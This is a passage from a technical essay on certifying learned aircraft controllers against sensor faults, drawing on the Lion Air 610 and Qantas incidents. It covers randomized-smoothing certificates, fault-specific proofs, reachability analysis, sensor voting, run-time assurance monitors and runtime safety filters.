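Changing the norm would not achieve this without the physics. Restating the smoothing budget as an L-infinity limit would still give 0.037 degrees per reading, because the worst case is an error of that size on all 600 readings. Even the 6-degree limit is too small to cover the Lion Air bias or the Qantas spike, however short the spike is.

### Why a larger radius would not solve the problem

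Better proofs may produce larger radii, but a radius can be too large. If a controller's command were certified not to change for any error up to 21 degrees, the controller would have to issue the same command at a true angle of attack of 2 degrees as at 23. It would tolerate the Lion Air bias but fail to react to a stall.

With a 21-degree bias, a true angle of attack of 2 degrees produces a reading of 23. A healthy sensor on a stalled aircraft at 23 degrees produces the same reading. The stalled aircraft needs a firm nose-down command, but an aircraft at 2 degrees that has just taken off must not get one. However it is trained or verified, a policy that receives only this reading can't tell the two situations apart, so it will give the wrong command in one of them.

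The policy needs more information, such as data from other sensors, a model of how the aircraft should have moved, or a memory of recent readings. A memory would help with the Qantas spikes, since an aircraft's angle of attack can't plausibly jump by 48 degrees and return within a second or two. It would help less with the Lion Air sensor, which had been wrong since before take-off.

### Where norm bounds do work

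A reasonable argument for norm-based certificates is that most sensor errors are small, unlike the extreme failures above. Sensors have noise, imperfect calibration and slow drift on every flight, and a controller that mishandled those would be useless even if it could handle a 21-degree bias.

The reply is largely right for a single decision. If calibration leaves an error of a quarter of a degree and the certified radius is 0.67 degrees, the error can't change the command, whatever its sign and however it varies over time. L-infinity proofs for the closed loop extend this to a whole flight. The controller with the 6-degree limit could tolerate a quarter-degree bias, some drift and a few larger disturbances together, provided their sum stayed below 6 degrees at every reading.

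Designers can also handle ordinary noise, as long as they include it in the simulated flights and don't count it toward the episode budget. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees has an L2 norm of about 2.4 degrees over 600 readings, well above the budget of 0.9 degrees.

The reply fails for calibration error under a whole-flight L2 budget. The pitch controller's budget covers a quarter-degree bias for only 13 readings, or about two-thirds of a second. It covers slow drift only a little better. An error that grows steadily from zero can reach at most 0.064 degrees by the end of the 30 seconds. Bias and drift are among the most common sensor errors, and they persist, which an L2 budget penalises most.

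Small-error certificates are also more useful if another system removes the large errors. On the A330, according to the ATSB, a step in one sensor that was too small to trigger the comparison had a constant but very minor effect on the computed angle. If a learned controller sat behind a similar filter, its certificate would have to cover every error the filter lets through. The designer can't derive this set from the filter's threshold alone, because on the Qantas flight a much larger error got through as a result of its timing. The certificate also has to cover the error as it leaves the filter, since on that flight a spike of under a second came out as a smaller error that lasted longer.

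### What the size of an error leaves out

A certificate computed in flight is centred on whatever reading the sensor supplies. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this their central criticism of certified robustness. They point out that an input that an attacker has already altered can still have a certificate, so a certificate is not evidence that the input is genuine.

The argument is about deliberate attacks on classifiers, but it also applies to a broken sensor. Suppose the true pitch angle is 2 degrees and the sensor reads 23. The controller commands nose down for all 1,000 noisy copies of the reading, so the certified radius is 1.23 degrees, the largest that 1,000 samples can give. The certificate correctly implies that the command would be the same for any true angle between 21.77 and 24.23 degrees, but the actual angle is far outside that range.

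Cullen and colleagues consider treating a small radius as a warning, since altered inputs often lie close to a point where the output changes. They call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. For large sensor faults it is probably misleading, because a 21-degree bias moves the reading far past every such point, to where the radius is greatest. They also object that an attacker can use certificates to find weak inputs. That matters for security but not for accidental sensor faults, which don't involve a search for weak inputs.

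They acknowledge that the guarantee still holds if the error is known to be smaller than the certified size. For an aircraft, evidence that the error is that small has to come from the sensor's maker, its maintenance records and onboard monitoring.

They also note that the usual norms are unlikely to cover geometric changes, such as rotating or shifting an image. A learned taxiing controller could have this problem if its camera mount slipped slightly, because a small rotation can change almost every pixel. A delay in a signal over time is equivalent to a shift in an image. If the angle of attack rises at 5 degrees a second for 2 seconds, a 0.1-second delay makes 40 readings wrong by half a degree each. That error has an L2 norm of 3.2 degrees, more than three times the budget, although each reading was correct when the sensor took it. On the Qantas flight, the two channels of one flight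 computer sampled the spiking data at slightly different times, and the resulting mismatch ended that computer's control of the elevators.

A norm can even rank two faults in the wrong order. The permanent 5-degree bias, which the controller with the 9-degree target tolerates, has an L2 norm of 122 degrees. Suppose instead that the sensor freezes at 4 degrees when the true angle is 4. The controller calculates a deviation of 5 degrees and raises the angle by 2.5. Because the reading stays at 4, the controller raises the angle by another 2.5 degrees at every step.

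| Reading | True angle | Sensor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0° | 4° | 0° |
| 2 | 6.5° | 4° | 2.5° |
| 3 | 9.0° | 4° | 5.0° |
| 4 | 11.5° | 4° | 7.5° |
| 5 | 14.0° | 4° | 10.0° |

The fifth command takes the aircraft to 16.5 degrees, past the stall. The errors up to then have an L2 norm of 13.7 degrees, about a ninth of the norm for the harmless bias. A biased sensor still responds when the aircraft moves, so the controller can settle at a wrong but steady angle. A frozen sensor doesn't respond, so the controller never stops correcting. The L-infinity norm ranks these two faults correctly, but it gives no warning at the first reading, when the frozen sensor's error is zero.

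The direction of the error also matters, and a norm doesn't capture it. A sensor that reads low can lead the pitch controller into a stall. In the Lion Air and Qantas cases, the sensors read high and the automatic systems pushed the nose down. A 21-degree bias in that direction would make the example controller settle at −12 degrees, well below its 15-degree limit. The aircraft would dive towards the ground without violating the safety property "never stall", so the property would also need limits on descent and altitude.

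The consequences also depend on what the aircraft is doing. On flight 888T, the frozen sensors led to disaster only when the crew began the low-speed checks. The A330's designers partly allowed for this. Below 500 feet, its stall protection acted only if a high angle of attack lasted for 2 seconds, and the computers would have rejected a sensor that stayed wrong for more than 1 second. Spikes like those on the Qantas flight therefore couldn't have triggered the protection near the ground.

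Hazard analysis takes these circumstances into account by working backwards from an accident to the commands that could cause it. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt one such method to learned policies and apply it to a simulated delivery drone. They divide the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and look for unsafe commands in each. The Qantas pitch-down fits one of their categories well, a command of the right type in the wrong context, because pushing the nose down is correct at an angle of attack of 26 degrees but dangerous at 2.

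The method used by Senczyszyn and colleagues offers no formal guarantee and tests only a few sensor faults: varying levels of Gaussian noise, blockage of up to half the field of view, and delays of up to five frames. The delay tests cover a fault that norm-based certificates handle badly. But the method does not test for bias, drift or frozen values, so a policy could pass every sensor test without being tested on the faults that occurred on Lion Air 610 or flight 888T.

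## Can a certificate be built for a particular kind of fault?

A permanent bias makes all 600 readings of the example flight wrong by the same amount, so one number describes it. An L2 budget counts the 600 errors separately, so it covers a bias of only 0.074σ. A designer can instead certify a range of biases and show, for example, that the aircraft stays below 15 degrees for every fixed bias between −1 and 1 degree. This certificate can cover larger errors because it doesn't have to hold for error patterns that a fixed bias can't produce.

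| Fault | Numbers that describe it |
|---|---|
| Bias throughout the flight | Its size |
| Drift | Its growth per step |
| Bias that begins in flight | Its size and starting step |
| Frozen value | The step at which the sensor freezes |
| Delay | Its length in steps |
| Failed channels | Which channels they are |

Some of these numbers have so few possible values that an engineer can try them all. The pitch controller's sensor can freeze at only 600 steps. If about 9,400 simulated flights for each step all avoided a stall, they would show with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of flights are safe no matter at which step the sensor freezes. A fast simulator could feasibly run the 5.6 million flights this requires. A bias needs a different method because it can take any value in a range, and safe flights at 0.5 and 0.6 degrees do not prove that flights at 0.55 are safe.

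### Adding noise to the fault's parameters

Image researchers met this problem with rotations. *TSS* (2020) explains that rotating an image produces a change whose norm is too large for ordinary smoothing. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) adds noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. Its classifier rotates copies of the image by random angles and takes a vote, so the certified radius is an angle.

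The proof relies on rotations adding up, so that turning an image by 5 degrees and then by 10 is the same as turning it by 15. An unwanted rotation then only shifts the centre of the random angles, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies. On a pixel grid, interpolation and rounding make this only approximately true. Fischer and colleagues must therefore bound the interpolation error, and they offer three defences whose guarantees differ in strength.

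A type of transformation is called resolvable if applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a single one of the same type. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods handled only simple resolvable transformations, such as shifting and rotating an image. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies robustness to any combination of resolvable transformations. All four papers are about images, not control.

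Some sensor faults suit the method better than rotations do because they add exactly. A bias of 1 degree plus a bias of 2 degrees is a bias of 3 degrees, and drift rates add in the same way. Delays also add, but a controller can only lengthen a delay, so it can't add Gaussian noise centred on zero, which would sometimes shorten it. The method doesn't suit frozen values at all, because freezing a sensor a second time has no further effect.

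### One offset for the whole flight

For a bias, the pitch controller's computer would draw one Gaussian number W before take-off and add it to all 600 readings. If the sensor has a fixed bias b, the policy receives the true value plus b + W at every step. The bias only moves the centre of a single Gaussian, so the single-decision proof covers the whole flight, with safe flights in place of votes. As an illustrative calculation, not a published result, suppose 99.9% of flights are safe with a healthy sensor and the requirement is 90%. The limit is again 1.81σ, or 0.9 degrees when σ is 0.5, but it now applies to the bias itself. The certificate therefore covers a bias about 24 times (√600) as large as it would if the noise were drawn separately for each reading. The new radius also doesn't shrink on longer flights.

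Adding the offset can reduce the sensor bias that a controller tolerates, as the simple controller that removes half of each measured deviation from 9 degrees shows. This controller stalls only if its readings are at least 6 degrees too low. When the offset has a σ of 1.94 degrees, 99.9% of its flights are safe, and the certificate covers a bias of 3.5 degrees. This bound is exact, because a sensor that reads 3.5 degrees low leaves 90% of the flights safe. Without the offset, the same controller would tolerate any low bias under 6 degrees on every flight.

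The certificate applies only if the aircraft flies with the random offset. Noise drawn separately for each reading partly averages out, but a bad offset lasts until landing. To cover the 21-degree bias of Lion Air 610, σ would have to be 11.6 degrees, far less than the 284 degrees needed with per-reading noise. But about a third of flights would then take off with an added error larger than 11.6 degrees. Even with a healthy sensor, the simple controller would stall on 30% of flights. A controller that met the 99.9% requirement could make almost no use of the angle-of-attack reading.

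The bias and W must also be independent. Kumar and colleagues warn that a controller's actions can reveal the noise it received, and here the first few commands could reveal the offset for the rest of the flight. A vane fitted wrongly before take-off meets the independence condition, but a worn vane that is less accurate at steeper angles may not, because W influences the angle.

The certificate does not cover a bias that begins halfway through the flight, since no constant offset produces that pattern. The designer can also add ordinary per-reading noise, again with σ at 0.5. If 99.9% of flights are still safe, the two kinds of noise together cover a bias of 0.9 degrees that lasts the whole flight, but only 0.07 degrees if the bias starts at reading 301. Per-reading noise alone would cover 0.05 degrees for the bias that starts at reading 301.

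### Noise in chosen channels

If only some inputs can be wrong, the controller can add noise to only those. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) does this for a language model that labels network traffic as harmless or malicious. The method adds noise only to the features an attacker can set directly, of which there are 14 to 27, depending on the dataset. The usual certified radius then holds for errors confined to those features.

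On one dataset, the classifier abstained on up to 68% of inputs when every feature received noise and on 8% when only the chosen features did. Most of that difference probably arose because the model was trained with noise only in the chosen features. Against a model trained with noise in every feature, the advantage was 4 to 19 percentage points. Adding noise to a matched random set of features, with matching training, worked about as well as adding it to the chosen set. The choice of features determines which errors the certificate covers, but it may not improve the results much.

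Unequal noise is less drastic and suits a controller whose inputs have different units. Suppose the pitch controller adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees to the angle of attack and 5 knots to the airspeed. The certificate covers every pair of errors for which

(angle error / 0.5)² + (speed error / 5)² < Φ⁻¹(pA)².

If 90% of the copies agree, the right-hand side is 1.64. Errors of 0.4 degrees and 3 knots give a sum of 1.0, so together they can't change the command.

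A designer who adds no noise to a channel assumes that the channel is correct. On Lion Air 610, the faulty angle-of-attack reading also altered the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. A certificate that covered only angle-of-attack errors would not have applied to that flight, even with an unlimited radius.

### Channels that may be wrong by any amount

Ablation hides inputs instead of adding noise to them. The controller runs the policy many times, each time on a few randomly chosen channels, and takes a vote over the outputs. A faulty channel can affect only the runs that include it, so the size of its error doesn't matter.

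Suppose a controller has 12 input channels and each copy shows 3. One faulty channel appears in a quarter of the copies. In the worst case, all of those copies switch their votes from the winning command to the runner-up, so the command can't change if the winner has more than 75% of the vote. Two faulty channels affect 45% of the copies, and the winner needs more than 95%. Three affect 62%, so even a unanimous vote could be overturned.

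The same calculation works for readings over time. If the pitch controller decides from the last 20 readings and each copy shows only one of them, a spike lasting 0.4 seconds affects 8 readings and 40% of the votes. A choice that wins more than 90% of the votes would still win after a spike of any height, including the 48-degree error on the Qantas flight. However, a policy that sees one reading at a time can't tell whether the angle is rising or falling.

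Ablation works badly when a decision depends on a combination of inputs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on pairs of images and captions that were harmless separately but offensive together. The method certified none of the pairs, whatever share of the input it kept. Whether an angle of attack needs correcting may similarly depend on the airspeed, and an ablated copy that shows only one of the two would be of little use.

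Their paper is mainly about inputs that mix numbers with categories. On an aircraft, these could be the angle of attack and a flag for the flap position. Separate certificates for the two don't cover errors in both at once. Suppose a controller switches from nose up to hold at a reading of 11 degrees, and a wrong flap flag lowers that threshold to 9.5. At a reading of 9 degrees, neither a 1-degree error nor a wrong flag changes the command on its own, but the two together do.

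Hybrid smoothing adds Gaussian noise to numerical inputs and randomly replaces categorical ones, so it handles both at once. For each permitted change of category, it finds the worst base policy that fits the observed vote share. The Neyman–Pearson lemma reduces this to finding one cut-off, which a computer can do by repeatedly halving the search range. The guarantee is the lowest resulting vote share across all permitted changes.

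Delattre and colleagues tested the method on census records and on a safety filter for images with text. In the census test, the certificate covered numerical errors up to 1.9 for over 30% of records when no category could change. When two categories could change, it covered no records for errors above 0.75. In the filter test, the certificate covered image changes up to 3.76 on average when the attacker could also add one word fragment to the text, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covered only the image.

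A flight controller would probably have smaller radii. The filter reports a danger if more than 0.0046% of the noisy copies are flagged, so an input flagged in half of its copies gets a radius of 3.9σ, whereas a majority vote would give it a radius of zero. The calculation also took about 500 seconds per input on a powerful graphics processor.

### Carrying an unknown bias through a proof

Reachability analysis needs no added noise. To analyse a fixed bias b, an engineer can treat it as an extra aircraft state that never changes. The starting set then contains every permitted bias, and each later set pairs each bias with the aircraft states that may result from it.

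How much it helps to know that the bias is fixed depends on the controller. For the one that removes half of each measured deviation, a constant error is the worst case, so an analysis can certify errors of up to 6 degrees whether or not it assumes the error is constant. Another controller might overcorrect by removing one and a half times the measured deviation. If it starts on its 9-degree target, a fixed bias can push it off target by at most 1.5 times the bias, but an error that changes sign at every reading can push it off by almost three times the size of the error. An analysis that lets the error vary can therefore certify errors of only up to 2 degrees, while one that assumes a fixed bias can certify up to 4.

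Much of the method needed to certify a controller against a fixed sensor bias already exists. *POLAR-Express* (2023) argues that tight reachable sets require tracking how the states depend on each other across time steps. A fixed bias is one such dependency. *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library* (2023) applies reachability to a quadrotor with a conventional adaptive controller, and defines the reachable set from a range of initial states or parameter values. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) includes measurement noise. There seems to be no published proof for a learned flight controller with one fixed sensor bias.

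The closest result allows the error to change at every instant. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, divide the possible states into a fine grid and work backwards from the unsafe set to compute the worst future distance from it at each point. One of their cases, much like that of Rober and colleagues, is a taxiing aircraft steered by a network and a simple rule.

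Lin, Pinto and Bansal measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then asked how many of those errors a safe controller could tolerate. From its starting point, the aircraft was certain to stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of the measured ones. When the limits were widened to cover 99.7%, this was no longer certain, although other steering settings were still safe at that level. The 0.32% of errors outside the 99.68% limits matter in practice because, at an assumed 20 images a second, a 20-second run would include about one such error.

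The second case, a rover that loses track of its position in the dark, is closer to drift. The limit on its position error grows by 0.1 metres a second until it turns on its headlights. The researchers also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting point, but the simulations missed many starting points that the analysis proved unsafe. They missed them because random errors tend to cancel out, and the danger comes from errors that keep pushing the rover in the same direction.

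Treating the bias as a state increases the computing time. The taxiing calculation used 101 grid points for each of three state variables and took at most 2 seconds. Adding a fourth variable for one bias would multiply the number of points by 101. If the time grew in proportion, the calculation would take up to about three and a half minutes with one bias and nearly six hours with two.

In *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) train a network to define a set of safe states, and prove conditions under which a controller keeps a robot inside that set despite sensor faults and attacks. It is one of the few methods of this kind designed for control from the start.

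### How wrong can the sensor model be?

Kraske and colleagues describe a fault as a change in the sensor's statistics. They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with finite sets of states, commands and readings, and a table that gives the probability of each reading in each true state. They compute the largest δ such that the policy's expected reward stays above a threshold even if every probability in the table changes by up to δ. This δ is a change in probability, not an error in degrees.

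They call the problem "sticky" if the changed table must stay fixed and "non-sticky" if it may vary with the run's history. For example, suppose a rover measures the grain size of some sand and then its texture, and it can cross large smooth grains or small angular ones. If the sand is large and angular, the rover would get stuck. The most harmful texture reading is "smooth" if the rover has measured the size correctly and "angular" if it hasn't. A sensor with fixed statistics can't make "smooth" more likely in the first case and "angular" more likely in the second.

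For a 10% loss of reward, the rover's policy tolerates a δ of 0.1078 in the sticky version and 0.1006 in the non-sticky one. Kraske and colleagues found the two values close in many of their problems. This is useful because the non-sticky value is always safe to use in place of the sticky one and is much easier to compute.

The search works because a larger δ only adds to the cases the guarantee must cover, so the guaranteed reward can never rise as δ grows. The algorithm first checks whether the policy tolerates a δ of 1. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keeps halving the interval. About 24 halvings locate the answer to within 10⁻⁷. At each step, the algorithm must find the table within δ of the original that gives the lowest reward.

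The non-sticky version is easier because the policy has a finite memory, so the worst table needs to depend only on what is in that memory, not on the full history. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In the sticky version, one probability can affect many moments of a run, and the computing time can grow exponentially.

The main scaling test was RockSample, in which a rover on a grid decides which rocks are worth collecting. The allowed loss of reward was 10%.

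| Grid | States | Time, non-sticky | Time, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 73 | 1.4 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 × 5 | 801 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| 7 × 7 | 6,273 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
| 8 × 8 | 16,385 | 1,844 s | Not reported |

The sticky times leave out some overhead and cover only 35 steps, while the other runs had no limit on steps. The sticky version also ran out of memory on two variants of a simpler problem, with just 14 and 16 states, so size was not the only difficulty. A pitch controller with 30 possible values each for angle, rotation rate and airspeed would have 27,000 states, more than any problem in the table.

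The tolerances varied widely. In the Tiger problem, where the player listens for a tiger before opening one of two doors, a δ of 0.003 was enough to reduce the reward by 5%. In RockSample on a 5 × 5 grid, it took a δ of 0.14 to cause the same loss. No change to the sensor could reduce the reward by more than 35%, so any δ was acceptable if a loss that large was allowed.

In another case, two policies for inspecting factory parts both let through about one faulty part in a hundred. One relied on a machine with 99% accuracy, while the other was designed for 90% accuracy and tolerated much larger errors in the sensor model. The second policy presumably measures more than once, since the chance of two independent mistakes in a row is about 1%.

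After a sticky change, the sensor's changed probabilities stay fixed, but each reading is still independent, so a second measurement helps in this case. It would not help if the sensor were jammed, because the same error would recur.

The method also handles large biases poorly, because its measure of fault size barely distinguishes them from small ones. Suppose the pitch sensor reports whole degrees, with an 80% chance of the correct value and a 10% chance of each neighbouring value. A 1-degree bias changes the probability of any one reading by at most 0.7, and a 21-degree bias changes it by at most 0.8.

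Kraske and colleagues also assume that a fault can't produce a reading that was impossible before it. If the original table gives zero probability to a reading of 23 degrees when the true angle is 2, the analysis excludes the Lion Air fault. A designer could give every reading a small initial probability, but would then have to specify how the policy responds to each one. The guarantee covers expected reward, so it concerns safety only if the reward measures safety.

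### Faults that nobody listed

A certificate built for particular faults covers only the faults on its list. A proof for every bias up to 4 degrees doesn't cover a 1-degree bias with a delay, or a sensor that freezes after drifting. With six kinds of fault there are 15 possible pairs, and separate proofs for the two faults in a pair don't cover them occurring together.

Hazard analysis and accident records can supply the list of faults, but real faults can be hard to foresee. Before the Qantas flight, few engineers would have listed an air data unit that labels one measurement's value as another measurement. A designer could have described the result as a series of spikes, but would also have had to specify their timing, because the timing let one spike through the filter.

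A norm-based certificate, by contrast, covers error patterns that nobody has thought of, but only if they are small. The pitch controller can get some of both kinds of coverage by adding one random offset per flight and fresh noise to each reading, each with σ at 0.5. If 99.9% of flights are still safe, a budget of 0.9 degrees covers a permanent bias of 0.5 degrees together with any other error with an L2 norm of up to 0.4 degrees, provided neither depends on the added noise. Spread over the whole flight, the 0.4-degree allowance is only 0.016 degrees per reading, so a persistent unlisted fault would still have to be tiny to be covered.

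## What do redundant sensors and run-time safeguards add?

A learned flight controller rarely has to rely on a single raw sensor. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that most aircraft are triple or quadruple redundant and use voting to identify failures. If such checks remove every large error, a certificate has to cover only the small errors that get through.

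### Voting and comparison

Suppose the pitch controller has three angle-of-attack vanes, each accurate to within 0.25 degrees when healthy. At a true angle of 9 degrees, two vanes read 8.9 and 9.1, while the third has the 21-degree Lion Air bias and reads 30. Averaging the three gives 16 degrees, whereas mid-value voting uses the middle reading, 9.1. With only one faulty vane, the middle reading either comes from a healthy vane or lies between two healthy ones, so it is within 0.25 degrees of the truth whatever the faulty vane reads. This protection works immediately, without the computer having to identify the faulty vane.

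Taking the middle of three vane readings can fail after a second fault, because if two vanes read far too high, the middle reading is too high as well. Flight computers therefore disconnect a vane when its reading differs from the others by more than a threshold τ. If the remaining two later disagree, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one.

Measurements of other physical quantities can also show that a sensor is wrong. In steady, wings-level flight, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch attitude minus the climb angle. If the nose points 5 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 3 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 2 degrees, so a vane reading of 23 degrees can't be right. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, calls this a check of dynamic consistency. The check is coarse,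 since at 150 knots a 10-knot updraft changes the angle of attack by almost 4 degrees before the pitch attitude changes. It also needs measurements that don't depend on the faulty vane, unlike the captain's airspeed and altitude readings on Lion Air 610.

If no trustworthy reading is left, the aircraft can revert to a simpler control law that doesn't need one. A pitch controller might hold a fixed pitch attitude and engine power, which gives up stall protection but avoids using the false angle-of-attack reading. Simpler laws can also guard against faults in the main controller. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a secondary controller based on the control laws of the earlier and simpler 747.

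### What a threshold does for a certificate

Let δ be a sensor's error and e the error of the reference it is compared with, where e is never larger than η. The computer accepts the sensor while |δ − e| ≤ τ. Any error it accepts must then satisfy

|δ| ≤ τ + η.

Any fault larger than τ + η is therefore detected, so a certificate that covers faults up to that size covers every undetected fault.

A threshold τ below 0.5 degrees would cause false alarms, because two healthy vanes can differ by that much. If the controller averages two vanes and one of them may be faulty, the largest undetected error in the average is τ/2 + 0.25 degrees. The table compares this error with the three limits from earlier examples.

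| Threshold τ | Largest undetected error | Within the 0.67° radius for one decision? | L2 norm over 600 readings (budget 0.9°) | Within the 6° limit of the closed-loop proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.5° | Yes | 12.2° | Yes |
| 2° | 1.25° | No | 30.6° | Yes |
| 5° | 2.75° | No | 67.4° | Yes |

Fault detection works well with the L-infinity proof, which allows an error of the permitted size at every reading. It doesn't guarantee that errors stay within the whole-flight L2 budget, because an undetected fault can last for the entire flight. A certificate for a fixed bias isn't enough either, because the detection threshold limits the size of an error but not its pattern.

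### When detection fails

Redundant vanes add less protection when a single cause can disable all of them. If each vane fails on one flight in 10,000 and failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three flights in 100 million. If just 1% of each vane's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as freezing water, the figure rises to about one flight in a million. The vanes may then give the same wrong value, as the two frozen sensors on flight 888T could have done, and the bound τ + η no longer holds because the reference is wrong too.

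Adding copies of the controller has the same weakness, because three computers running the same network would issue the same wrong command for the same wrong reading. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

**Slow drift.** Comparing a drifting vane with a healthy one eventually reveals the drift, but until then the controller flies with a growing error, which the certificate has to cover. A check for sudden jumps may never catch the drift. If the computer rejects only changes of more than 1 degree between readings, a drift of 0.02 degrees per reading passes every time and reaches 12 degrees by the end of the 30-second flight. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) describe a deliberate version, called a drag-off attack, in *Robust Multi-Agent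 Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*. The attacker matches the genuine satellite signal, captures the receiver, and then moves the reported position away slowly enough to look like plausible motion.

**Delay before detection.** A flight computer usually waits for several odd readings before disconnecting a sensor, so that it doesn't lose healthy sensors to brief glitches. The bound on undetected errors doesn't apply during that wait. Suppose the simple controller that removes half of each measured deviation from 9 degrees averages two vanes, and one suddenly reads 21 degrees low. The first command raises the true angle from 9 to 14.25 degrees, and the second raises it to 16.9, past the stall. A real aircraft responds more slowly, but the designer still has to show that detection finishes before the aircraft uses up its stall margin.

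Holding the last good value during the wait, as the A330's computers did for 1.2 seconds, replaces a large error with a frozen reading. The example controller keeps correcting because the reading does not change. With a held value of 8 degrees, the aircraft stalls after 0.7 seconds.

### A monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to the controller. A trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a trusted backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The pattern dates from the 1990s, when engineers called it the Simplex architecture. ASTM's standard names four parts besides the untrusted "complex function":

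- The input manager checks incoming data, including their dynamic consistency.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft or the controller with a trigger threshold.
- The switch selects whose commands reach the aircraft.
- The recovery function issues commands intended to keep the aircraft safe.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain two of the rules in *ASTM F3269*. The untrusted controller may operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. The four parts must also meet the development assurance level that the controller's task demands. This level, from A (highest) to E, expresses the rigour required of an item according to the worst effect of its failure.

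For the pitch controller, the recovery function could be a conventional law that lowers the nose. Suppose undetected sensor errors reach 1.25 degrees, the aircraft pitches up at no more than 10 degrees a second, switching takes 0.1 seconds, and the backup needs another 0.1 seconds to stop the rise. The aircraft could then rise 2 degrees before the backup stops it, so to stay within the 15-degree limit, the monitor must switch at a reading of 15 − 1.25 − 2 = 11.75 degrees or lower. If undetected errors could reach 21 degrees, the monitor would have to switch at −8 degrees, and the backup would be flying the aircraft almost all the time.

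The safeguard needs a limit on sensor error as much as the policy does. If a vane that reads 21 degrees low supplies both the policy and the monitor, the monitor won't switch before the stall. For this reason, the standard has an input manager, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) specifies that monitors receive trusted inputs.

Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup, monitor and switching logic thoroughly in advance. Another doesn't require a verified backup, but computes its future path on board and keeps the latest path known to be safe. If a sensor is faulty, however, that computation starts from the wrong state.

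### Storing the network's mistakes

A safety net is a safeguard that corrects individual outputs. Christensen and colleagues built one for HCAS and VCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance systems. They trained networks to imitate the systems' advisory tables, ran the networks on every table entry, and saved the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry and uses the saved correction if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

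Among networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers of 25 to 200 neurons each, with each configuration trained five times, those with 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
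| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both fit in the memory of a current flight management computer, and the advisories are needed only once a second. A less accurate network needs more memory for its corrections, but its corrected output is just as correct. The VCAS corrections are large because the networks get about 800,000 entries wrong, although Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

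The guarantee holds only at the table's entries. If the 41 bearing values in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can move an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. A persistent bearing error of about 5 degrees was enough to cause a collision when the ACAS Xu networks were used, although that error, unlike rounding, was chosen to do harm. The original tables interpolate between entries, and an earlier safety net verified continuous regions instead of single points.

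A safety net does not protect against sensor error, since a wrong reading makes it return the correct advisory for the wrong situation. It also needs a table of correct answers to check against, which a pitch controller trained by reinforcement learning usually lacks.

### Filtering actions or observations

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests two safeguards on simulated delivery drones. In each episode, about 65 drones fly along crossing and merging routes. Every second, each drone's learned policy slows it down, speeds it up or holds its speed, using positions and speeds derived from satellite navigation. The policy was trained with accurate data. A near mid-air collision means two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

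The error model is

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ, with |ξ − s| ≤ κ in each component,

where s is the true traffic state, o is what the policy receives, and ξ is a false state chosen to hide danger. R runs from 0 (no degradation) to 1. The limit κ is 60 metres for position and 2 metres a second for speed, and headings are assumed to be correct. At R = 0.5, for example, a reported position can be wrong by up to 30 metres in each direction.

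Both safeguards assume a degradation level, R_max, and estimate the most dangerous traffic state consistent with the data. At R_max = 0.7, they shift each drone in a pair 42 metres towards the other along each axis in the estimate and increase the pair's closing speed.

**Action filtering** then checks the policy's command against a safety score,

h = (distance² − 100²) + α × (relative position · relative velocity).

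The last term is negative when the drones are approaching. The filter accepts a command if h will be at least 80% of its current value one second later. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest acceptable command, or the least bad one if none is acceptable.

**Observation filtering** replaces the reported traffic state with the most dangerous state consistent with the reading, then lets the policy choose the command. CARRL, the method of Everett and colleagues, also plans for the worst true state consistent with a reading, but it does so by comparing guaranteed lower bounds on the value of each command.

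Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes per setting. Action filtering did not measurably change the number of near mid-air collisions at any R_max. The results for observation filtering with R_max = 0.7 and α = 5 seconds were as follows:

| Degradation R | Near mid-air collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
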